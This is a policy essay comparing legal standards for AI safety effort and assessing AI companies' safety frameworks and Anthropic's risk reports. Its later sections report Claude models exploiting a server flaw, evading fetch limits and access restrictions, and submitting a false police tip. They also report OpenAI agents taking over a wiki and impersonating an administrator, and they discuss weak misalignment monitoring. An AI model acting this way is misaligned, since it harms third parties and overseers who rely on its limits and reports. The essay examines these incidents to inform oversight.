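
If a company can't arrange even that, the remaining choice is whether to let it release the model anyway. California's officials now lean towards stricter treatment. Their recommendations of November 2026 call for state baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The published summary mentions no exception for small firms. Other industries work this way to some extent. For example, a small airline may have simpler paperwork than a large one, but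 it can't fly passengers in a plane it can't afford to maintain.

The main objection is that a ban based on what a company can afford would leave the market to a few rich developers, some of which help to write the rules. A ban is much easier to defend when it depends on a test result. A start-up could release a model that passed a cheap screening test. A model that failed would go to public testers for further testing, and the start-up would have to hold it back only if the testers confirmed the danger and nobody could provide adequate safeguards.

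Screening tests sometimes flag safe models, and a small developer has less money to survive a false alarm. A three-month wait for public testers could bankrupt a start-up whose model later turns out to be safe. A short deadline for the testers would reduce that risk, but the law would still need a rule on whether the company may go ahead if they missed it. For a model that might help someone make a virus, especially one with open weights, waiting is the safer default, and the government could compensate the company if the alarm proved false.

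## How much safety effort is reasonable

A developer can nearly always do more to make a model safer. It can test for another month, hire more people to attack the model, or release it to fewer customers. The law needs a way to decide when a developer has done enough, even if the company could afford to do more. Four legal tests are available, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same safeguard is required.

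A hypothetical company has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs other people $100 billion. A safeguard costing $80 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000. Expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, would then fall from $100 million a year to $50 million.

| Test | What it compares | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
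| Negligence (the Learned Hand formula) | The safeguard's cost with the expected harm it prevents | It may skip the safeguard, because $80 million is more than $50 million |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The same two amounts, with the scales tilted towards safety | It must buy the safeguard if cost may reach three times the benefit, or $150 million |
| A fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 a year | The remaining risk with the limit | It may not operate, even with the safeguard |
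| Marginal risk | The model's risk with the risk from a rival's model | It may skip the safeguard if the rival's model already poses the same risk |

### Negligence and the Learned Hand formula

The negligence test comes from an accident in New York Harbor. In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose from a pier after a tug's crew had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge sank, although nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat.

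In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless. Judge Learned Hand's opinion made the owner's duty depend on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that crews were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbour during short January days, so somebody was likely to do the work badly. It was therefore fair to require an attendant aboard during working hours. He left open whether the attendant also had to stay at night, since the barge should not become his "prison". The owner had to bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

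To apply the formula, the invented company should compare the cost of the safeguard with the expected harm it would prevent. The whole expected harm is $100 million and the safeguard removes half the risk, so the company should compare $80 million with $50 million. Comparing the cost with the full $100 million would make sense only if the safeguard removed the whole risk. Under the formula, the company is not negligent if it goes without the safeguard at $80 million, but it would be if the same safeguard cost $40 million.

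This test stops companies from spending $80 million on a safeguard worth $50 million, when the same money might prevent more harm elsewhere. Its weakness is that the company saves the money while others bear the risk. If the company reasonably skips the safeguard and the disaster happens, the victims can't recover their $100 billion in losses through a negligence claim.

A company also can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors take the same risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did without one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. For the same reason, Kierans and colleagues think voluntary AI standards already have some legal force.

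### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under case law dating from a 1949 coal-mining dispute, a company can refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

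HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross. Its nuclear specialists start from figures it gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a measure could cost up to three times its benefit before the disproportion was gross. For risks to the public, the factor was two where the risk was low and ten where it was high. The invented safeguard costs 1.6 times its benefit, so the company would have to buy it under any of these factors. At a factor of ten, the company would have to spend up to $500 million a year to prevent $50 million of expected harm.

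Giving safety this much extra weight makes some sense when the company itself estimates the risk, because other people suffer the consequences if its estimate is too low. But a factor of ten also means spending a lot for each gain in safety, and customers may pay much of that cost.

*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* is a 2025 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It reduces the test of whether risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) to two questions the company must answer: what more could it do, and why shouldn't it do that? Inspectors don't consider whether the company can afford a measure, and they hold small and large companies to the same standard. By this logic, being unable to pay for an adequate safeguard would not excuse a start-up from having it.

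The company may count lost profit as a cost, for example when a power station has to shut down while engineers fit new equipment. An AI developer could also count the sales it loses by delaying a model. In the earlier estimate for Anthropic, a four-week delay cost about $260 million. If the delay prevented $50 million of expected harm, it would cost about five times its benefit, so the developer could refuse it at a factor of three but not at a factor of ten. The choice of factor matters most for measures like this one, which developers are most likely to resist.

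The test has powerful critics. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) recounts that a 2011 judgment in Britain's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed asking only whether a measure is proportionate. Nail's law firm had lobbied for nearly identical wording.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) agrees that the nuclear industry has become too cautious. One example is a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the radiation dose that a member of the public receives from a nuclear site. That is less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts that the average person in Britain receives each year from all sources. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for nuclear employers and hoped to finish by the end of 2026. But Wangmo (2026), in *Government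 ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly by late September. If the new definition brought the factor close to one, the invented company could refuse the $80 million safeguard.

### Fixed limits on risk

Both tests so far allow any risk, however large, if reducing it costs enough, but a fixed limit does not. American aviation, for example, has a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give another example, from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

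Suppose a regulator set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the invented disaster. Even with the safeguard, the company's risk is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. The company would have to find more safeguards or stop, whatever the cost.

The nuclear figure limits one person's risk of death, but regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people. These separate limits vary widely for an accident with 1,000 deaths. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. The corresponding Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion.

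Some regulators deliberately set stricter limits for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident with 10 deaths, but only 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the allowed chance falls a hundredfold. If the regulator cared only about the expected number of deaths, a tenfold fall would be enough. The rule treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as much worse than 100 accidents that each kill 10.

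A regulator also has to decide what a risk limit applies to. Aviation's limit applies to each flight hour, so the number of failures it permits grows with the amount of flying. A fleet that flies 30 million hours a year could average one such failure about every 33 years and still comply, while one that flies ten times as much could average one about every three years. For AI, the limit could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies each ran a separate 1 in 10,000 risk, the industry's total would be about 1 in 1,000.

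The same problem arises when a limit covers only one way that harm could happen. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is roughly their sum. If an AI regulator allowed 1 in 10,000 for each path to disaster, a company could increase its total allowance by dividing the risk into more paths.

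Regulators can set a limit on risk by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries, or weighing costs and benefits. Most appear to have copied other industries. Koessler and colleagues suspect this won't work for AI, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. A limit set without systematically comparing benefits and harms could block a model that would save many more lives than it put at risk. Governments have a better claim than companies to make that comparison, as supporters of public limits argue.

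A negligence test can be stricter than a fixed limit. Suppose the invented company's risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, which the limit allows, and the company could halve that risk for $1 million a year. That would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so the company would be negligent not to do it, even though the limit would not require it.

British nuclear regulation avoids this gap by combining a limit with ALARP. According to ONR, the duty to reduce risk applies even when the risk is already broadly acceptable, though inspectors then pay little attention to it. A company can also do everything reasonably practicable and still have an unacceptable risk. The invented company would be in that position if it bought the $80 million safeguard and every other measure was grossly disproportionate. ONR is revising the principles that contain its numerical targets and expects to publish the final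 version in December 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

### Marginal risk and weaker competitors

Comparing a model with a baseline is often sensible, because whether a new model gives criminals more help than an old one is usually easier to judge than the total chance of a disaster. The baseline could be what a person can do without AI, the models available in a given year, or the company's own previous model. The dispute is about using a competitor's model as the baseline.

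*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six companies had published safety frameworks that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small, and promised to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act. Its original 2023 policy had allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". OpenAI set more conditions in its April 2025 framework. It would have to confirm rigorously that the other model was dangerous and poorly protected, and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would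 not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change, share information to support its decision, and stay more protective than the other developer.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If one company turns away a criminal who can get the same help from its rival a minute later, an $80 million safeguard may prevent very little harm. The company could spend the money on something more useful. It might also lose customers to the rival because its safeguards are inconvenient.

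In practice, the company would have to know a great deal about the rival's model, and testing can leave a company unsure even about its own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A rival may also keep some safeguards secret, and a company under pressure to release its own model has a reason to assume they are weak.

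Criminals would also have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. For example, a criminal may use a famous model because he has never heard of the rival's more dangerous one. If the famous model's developer relaxes its safeguards, the criminal gets help he would not otherwise have found.

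For accidents, the argument is weaker still. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, however other models behave. The same applies to loss of control. If one company's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, a second company's model with a separate 1 in 1,000 chance raises the total to about 1 in 500. So in the invented case, the company can use the rival's model as an excuse only if the two models are alternative ways of causing the same disaster.

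Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each developer may release a model that is 10% riskier than the most dangerous one on the market. After eight releases, the risk has more than doubled, even though every company complied. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would limit how far OpenAI could follow, but the least careful company would still determine the minimum standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules, by contrast, require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

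Relaxing a safeguard could also be legally dangerous, because adopting it showed that the company knew about the risk. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a man who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two was enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would not have prevented his illness, but courts in some places would still hold every operator liable.

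The argument for relaxing safeguards is most convincing when the rival's model is open-weight and the risk is a particular kind of misuse. The company can then test the rival's model itself, and nobody can withdraw the copies that criminals already have. Even then, regulators should track the total risk against a baseline that doesn't change with each release.

### When the disaster costs more than the company can pay

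Suppose the invented company has $20 billion to lose. Courts might order it to pay the full $100 billion, but it would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion. Its expected loss is therefore $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it. Each year, the safeguard prevents $50 million of expected harm to the public but saves the company only $10 million.

A company can lose money even on a safeguard that is clearly worth buying. If the price fell to $40 million, the safeguard would pass the negligence test, but the company would still lose $30 million a year by installing it. Its own savings would cover the cost only if it had at least $80 billion at stake. Anthropic, which had $131 billion in cash in October 2026, could in principle pay for the whole disaster, but most developers could not.

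Those figures apply if the company must pay for any disaster it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Buying the $40 million safeguard would then remove its whole expected bill of $20 million. This gives the company a stronger incentive to buy the safeguard, but the saving is still only half the cost.

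The law sometimes also caps liability. In the case that produced the Hand formula, the tug's owner could limit what it paid to a fixed fund. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar cap in American nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for a radiation accident to the most insurance the industry can get. Victims can collect up to that amount quickly, but the cap doesn't reduce the harm from the accident. Kierans and colleagues still see a use for caps as a reward for AI developers that adopt rigorous safety standards. That could work if certification made companies much safer. Otherwise the cap would further weaken their incentives, since a $5 billion cap would cut the invented company's saving from $10 million to $2.5 million.

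Compulsory insurance could restore much of the incentive. If the company had to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it, before the insurer's own costs. The company would then buy the safeguard if it cost $40 million, but not if it cost $80 million.

But the insurer would have to be able to pay $100 billion and to check that the safeguard worked. If it couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones, it would charge them the same, and being careful wouldn't lower a developer's premium. Insurers may also refuse to cover a disaster whose probability nobody can estimate. Damages and insurance are therefore unlikely to be enough for losses on this scale without rules that require safeguards in advance.

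### When nobody knows the probability

The invented case uses exact probabilities, which no developer has. Suppose instead that experts agree the safeguard would halve the risk, but their estimates of the risk without it range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 a year. The safeguard could then prevent from $500 million down to $500,000 in expected harm a year.

A court or regulator doesn't need an exact figure, though. It can work out how high the original risk must be for the answer to change:

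- Under the negligence test, the company must buy the safeguard if the original risk is above 1 in 625.
- Under ALARP with a factor of three, it must buy the safeguard if the original risk is above 1 in 1,875.
- Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, it may operate with the safeguard only if the original risk is no higher than 1 in 5,000.

Experts may agree on which side of such a line the risk falls even if they can't agree on a number. If they disagree about that too, the most pessimistic estimates matter most. Suppose the true risk is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Under the negligence test, a court that gave the higher figure just a 16% chance of being right would have to require the safeguard.

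Taken too far, this reasoning would let anyone justify any expense with a frightening enough estimate of the risk. The British rule provides some protection, because it requires companies to deal only with reasonably foreseeable risks. But a regulator still has to decide which experts to take seriously.

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for frontier AI, where uncertainty is high and many harms have no obvious price. They describe an alternative from climate planning, robust decision making, which means choosing an option that does acceptably well across many possible futures. In the invented case, buying the safeguard wastes at most $79.5 million a year, if the risk turns out to be tiny, while skipping it could leave society $420 million a year worse off, if the risk is 1 in 100. Someone who wants to avoid the larger mistake would buy it. Ziosi and colleagues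 caution that researchers have barely tested such methods on decisions about frontier AI.

Without reliable numbers, ALARP probably works best. Inspectors normally start from established good practice, and a company can't rely on a cost-benefit calculation alone. If it uses one, HSE also expects it to show how the result changes when the assumptions do. An AI developer could meaningfully explain why it had not tested for another month or restricted a dangerous function, even if it couldn't estimate the chance of a disaster. But good practice helps less with new technology. In novel cases, ONR treats it as only a starting point and expects the company to justify its choices in more detail.

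Hand's approach also works without numbers when a danger is obvious and the precaution is cheap, as with the unattended barge. It gives much less guidance about an expensive precaution against a disaster that has never happened.

A company can also make a marginal-risk comparison without knowing how likely a disaster is, because it can run the same tests on two models. But the results show only which model is more dangerous, and both may be far too dangerous to release.

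The difficulty of estimating risk affects fixed limits most, because somebody has to estimate the risk before comparing it with the limit. Fixed limits also give a company a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate the risk at each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the final estimate.

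For now, they recommend that companies base most release decisions on capability thresholds and use risk limits mainly to help set those thresholds, much as Campos and colleagues propose. An estimate above the risk limit could require the company to run more tests or notify its regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. It need not block the release automatically.

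## What AI companies have done under rules they wrote themselves

Developers have been publishing their own capability thresholds and safeguards since September 2023, which is long enough to judge how companies behave when they decide for themselves what risk management should contain. Some of the evidence is what they promised in their safety frameworks. Most of the rest comes from 2026, when outside reviewers examined some of their work and several of their models took unauthorised actions on other people's computers.

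### How the frameworks scored

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by December 2025, and at least six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from the risk management method of Campos and colleagues.

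One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it will accept in each area. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it covers it with important gaps, and 100% if there is almost no room for improvement. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process each count for a quarter of the total.

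Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best measure any of the twelve companies had for each criterion, such as OpenAI's safety advisory group and Anthropic's executive in charge of its framework.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best of all twelve |
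|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies can adopt practices that banks and power stations already use. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, which is well established elsewhere. For risk analysis, even the combined best answers reach only 39%, probably because some of the methods don't exist yet. A lack of methods therefore excuses low scores for risk analysis much better than low scores for governance.

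Nearly all the companies had the same three gaps. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the others scored 10% or less. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of attempts to trick the model that may succeed. Without such a standard and a stated limit on risk, nobody could calculate from any of the twelve frameworks how strong the safeguards have to be.

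The companies' frameworks look better when one only counts the topics they cover. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting a model's development in eight of the same twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% on this point. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide which risks are justifiable.

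The grades depend a good deal on who assigns them. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which developed the method they used as a benchmark and had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also assessed things other than the frameworks. They also graded what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careless company with a well-drafted framework would outscore a careful one that wrote little.

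### Promises that changed

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them in 2025. Both lost points.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It "may" show outside experts fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" them |
| Google DeepMind | It would update a model's safety case after new attack tests | It may update the case "if deemed necessary" |
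| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI research at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 pace | A threshold at "substantially" more than the historical pace |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing about competitors' risks | It may take account of competitors' risks when deciding on a release |

A company can have good reasons for such changes. It may learn that it set a threshold badly, or it may simplify a document while making its internal checks stricter. But neither company clearly explained these revisions, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change.

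The timing of xAI's revision looks bad. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published the next month, left out the thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

OpenAI also dropped a useful promise. In an early version of its framework, it set up a team to look for new categories of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". That promise directly addressed the most common gap in the 2025 grades.

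Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026. Its previous policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, but the new version no longer commits it to pause on its own. In an updated version of their study, Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length. Still, a promise to stop while rivals continue is about the most expensive one a developer can make, and critics of voluntary commitments expected companies to abandon promises of this kind.

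Anthropic, however, has expanded outside review. Its 2025 policy provided for a review about once a year that checked only whether the company had followed its procedures. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese news outlet that since October 2026, six people from the evaluation group METR have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. In the 2025 grades, all twelve companies scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside findings.

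These changes make Anthropic's practices easier to see, but the company has also given up a promise about what it would do. That is enough for people who think the law should mainly require disclosure, but much less reassuring to people who want a developer to be obliged to stop.

### The risks that large companies acknowledge

A framework covers only the risks that the company chose to include, so laws that let each company identify its own risks rely on companies to recognise the important ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked in *Unmitigated?* whether the world's largest companies publicly recognise important risks.

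The researchers took the 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for any statement that recognised one of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first sorting, and people checked each result. The researchers also wrote to 178 of the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the 1,000 largest. Most of these companies only use AI, so their silence is weak evidence about frontier developers. But 13 of the top 100, including Alphabet and Meta, develop general-purpose models. Eleven of those 13 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning that a model acts against the goals of the people who build or use it.

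Saeri and colleagues compared these results with ratings from their earlier survey of 272 experts. The risks that experts considered most severe were no more likely to appear in company documents than milder ones. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that competition between developers could lead them to release unsafe systems. Companies also showed no tendency to acknowledge the risks for which experts held them most responsible.

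That last result is weaker than it sounds for developers. The experts had given developers a high score for nearly every risk, so the scores had little variation for the companies' statements to match. And with 13 developers, one more admission would change a result by almost eight percentage points.

Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge risks to themselves. The chance that a company acknowledged a risk rose by about seven percentage points for each extra point of vulnerability on the experts' five-point scale. This fits the older finding, which Saeri and colleagues cite, that companies report what could hurt their own finances and neglect harm to others.

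Whether a company acknowledges a risk does not measure whether it manages that risk. A company that writes one sentence about misalignment in its annual report counts the same as one that also has 50 staff working on it, and a company that works hard on a risk without mentioning it is recorded as not acknowledging it. The researchers also looked for safeguards and found some at 71 of the 100 largest companies, but the companies so rarely linked a safeguard to a particular risk that nobody could judge whether it was adequate.

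The study also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because none was listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew their sample. These three might have acknowledged more or less than the average developer.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Much better evidence about one company, Anthropic, comes from reviewers who saw more than its public documents. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

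Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims, which resemble the smaller claims of a safety case. The main ones come down to this:

- The models probably can't do much harm without people noticing.
- The misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do great harm.
- A severe and general tendency to misbehave, hidden from Anthropic, is very unlikely.
- If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is less sure of this for a hidden, general tendency than for problems it knows about.

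In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July was low. But they believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards.

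A model that can't carry out a long, hidden attack is fairly safe even if its developer has trained it badly and monitors it carelessly, but that protection shrinks as Anthropic builds more capable models. The company would then have to rely on its claims about training and monitoring, which METR found less convincing.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. An example with invented numbers shows why this is serious. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to about 7.6%. If the methods wrongly rated a high risk "low" just 5% of the time, the chance would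 fall to about 0.6%.

The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

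In May, METR had already criticized the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from models that do research by themselves as very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this rating. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it objected that the argument ignored the dangers of research that AI speeds up considerably without fully automating it.

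In November, with much greater access, METR reviewed the August report's section on the same subject. METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since the February report. A company that sets the threshold, changes it and decides whether a model has crossed it has a lot of room to reach the answer it wants, even if it acts in good faith.

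### Claude's actions on real websites

METR's doubts about monitoring already had some concrete support when it published them on 20 October. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour during tests and in the company's own work. Claude had:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server
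- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered these cases much less serious than the four break-ins it had already disclosed, and said they had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, which makes that judgement hard to check.

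According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". If the police had believed the tip, they could have spent weeks on a false lead or questioned an innocent person before Anthropic knew its model had sent it.

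California's law would probably not have required Anthropic to report this, since nobody died or was injured and the tip hardly increased the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic published it anyway. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was a sensible precaution, but the break-ins Anthropic had disclosed in July were already a good reason to take it.

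### Whether the checks worked

On a favourable reading, self-regulation worked in 2026, because Anthropic published much more than a company intent on hiding its problems would have. The public knows about the false tip because Anthropic disclosed it, and about the weaknesses in the risk report because Anthropic let METR read the internal version. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other embarrassing disclosures by the company, including that agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

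Outside review also changed what Anthropic did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. It found a fourth only after it began gathering transcripts to share with METR and realised that its search had missed some. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR had already received a revised version of an earlier risk report while reviewing the original (METR, 2026).

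The incidents also affected how companies train their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Slowing training is a far greater burden on a developer than producing a report.

The unfavourable reading starts from how late Anthropic learned of these problems. The fourth break-in happened in January, and the company found it in August. It took two months to discover the false tip. The August risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automated filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company had failed to notice earlier. Anthropic was honest about all three once it knew, but it could not disclose them before then. During those eleven months, its public account of its safeguards was wrong, and nobody outside the company could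 have known.

The UK AISI, a public body, did no better in a similar position. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the institute's failed hacking test, the Claude model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected. So these mishaps partly reflect how hard the models are to contain, and moving the tests to government would not by itself have prevented them.

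A larger problem is that Anthropic mostly decided how much outsiders could see and say. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

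METR published unwelcome conclusions in May, October and November despite these ties. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can call a report inadequate but can't make Anthropic write a better one or hold back a model until it does.

Even with the new, closer access, evaluators cannot always publish the evidence they see. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a great deal of internal evidence and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors speed up their work. That reason is legitimate, and METR was allowed to describe what was missing, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement, much as it previously had to trust Anthropic's. A regulator with a legal right to see the same evidence could check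 it without giving it to competitors.

A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra, is that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A model that does well on a safety test may also only have learned to pass it. Until there are agreed methods, both auditors and government inspectors would have to rely on personal judgement.

The favourable reading is right about how Anthropic handled the problems it knew about. The company investigated them, published them and changed some of its practices, and outsiders could hardly have investigated them without its staff and records. But the unfavourable reading is right about the problems Anthropic didn't know about, and about who decides what is good enough. In October, reviewers chosen by the company found its case for safety inadequate, and no rule required anything to happen as a result.

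Most of this evidence also comes from the company that scored highest in the 2025 grades, so it may not describe the rest of the industry. Moody (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board, that some of them posed as an administrator, and that OpenAI apparently knew for months before the takeover became public. When a company discloses few incidents, outsiders can't tell whether it had few, failed to look for them, or chose not to disclose them.

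## What required safety management has achieved in other industries

No law required Anthropic to act on METR's criticism, but for decades laws have required companies in some other industries to manage their risks. Researchers and official inquiries have examined four cases closely enough to judge the results. In each case, the government relied on companies to do most of the analysis.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who did the analysis | Who checked it |
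|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals in US factories in the 1990s | Each factory, once state law required a plan | The factory | State officials and the public, through progress reports |
| British offshore oil after 1988 | The law, which required risks as low as reasonably practicable | The platform's operator | The regulator, HSE, which had to accept the operator's safety case |
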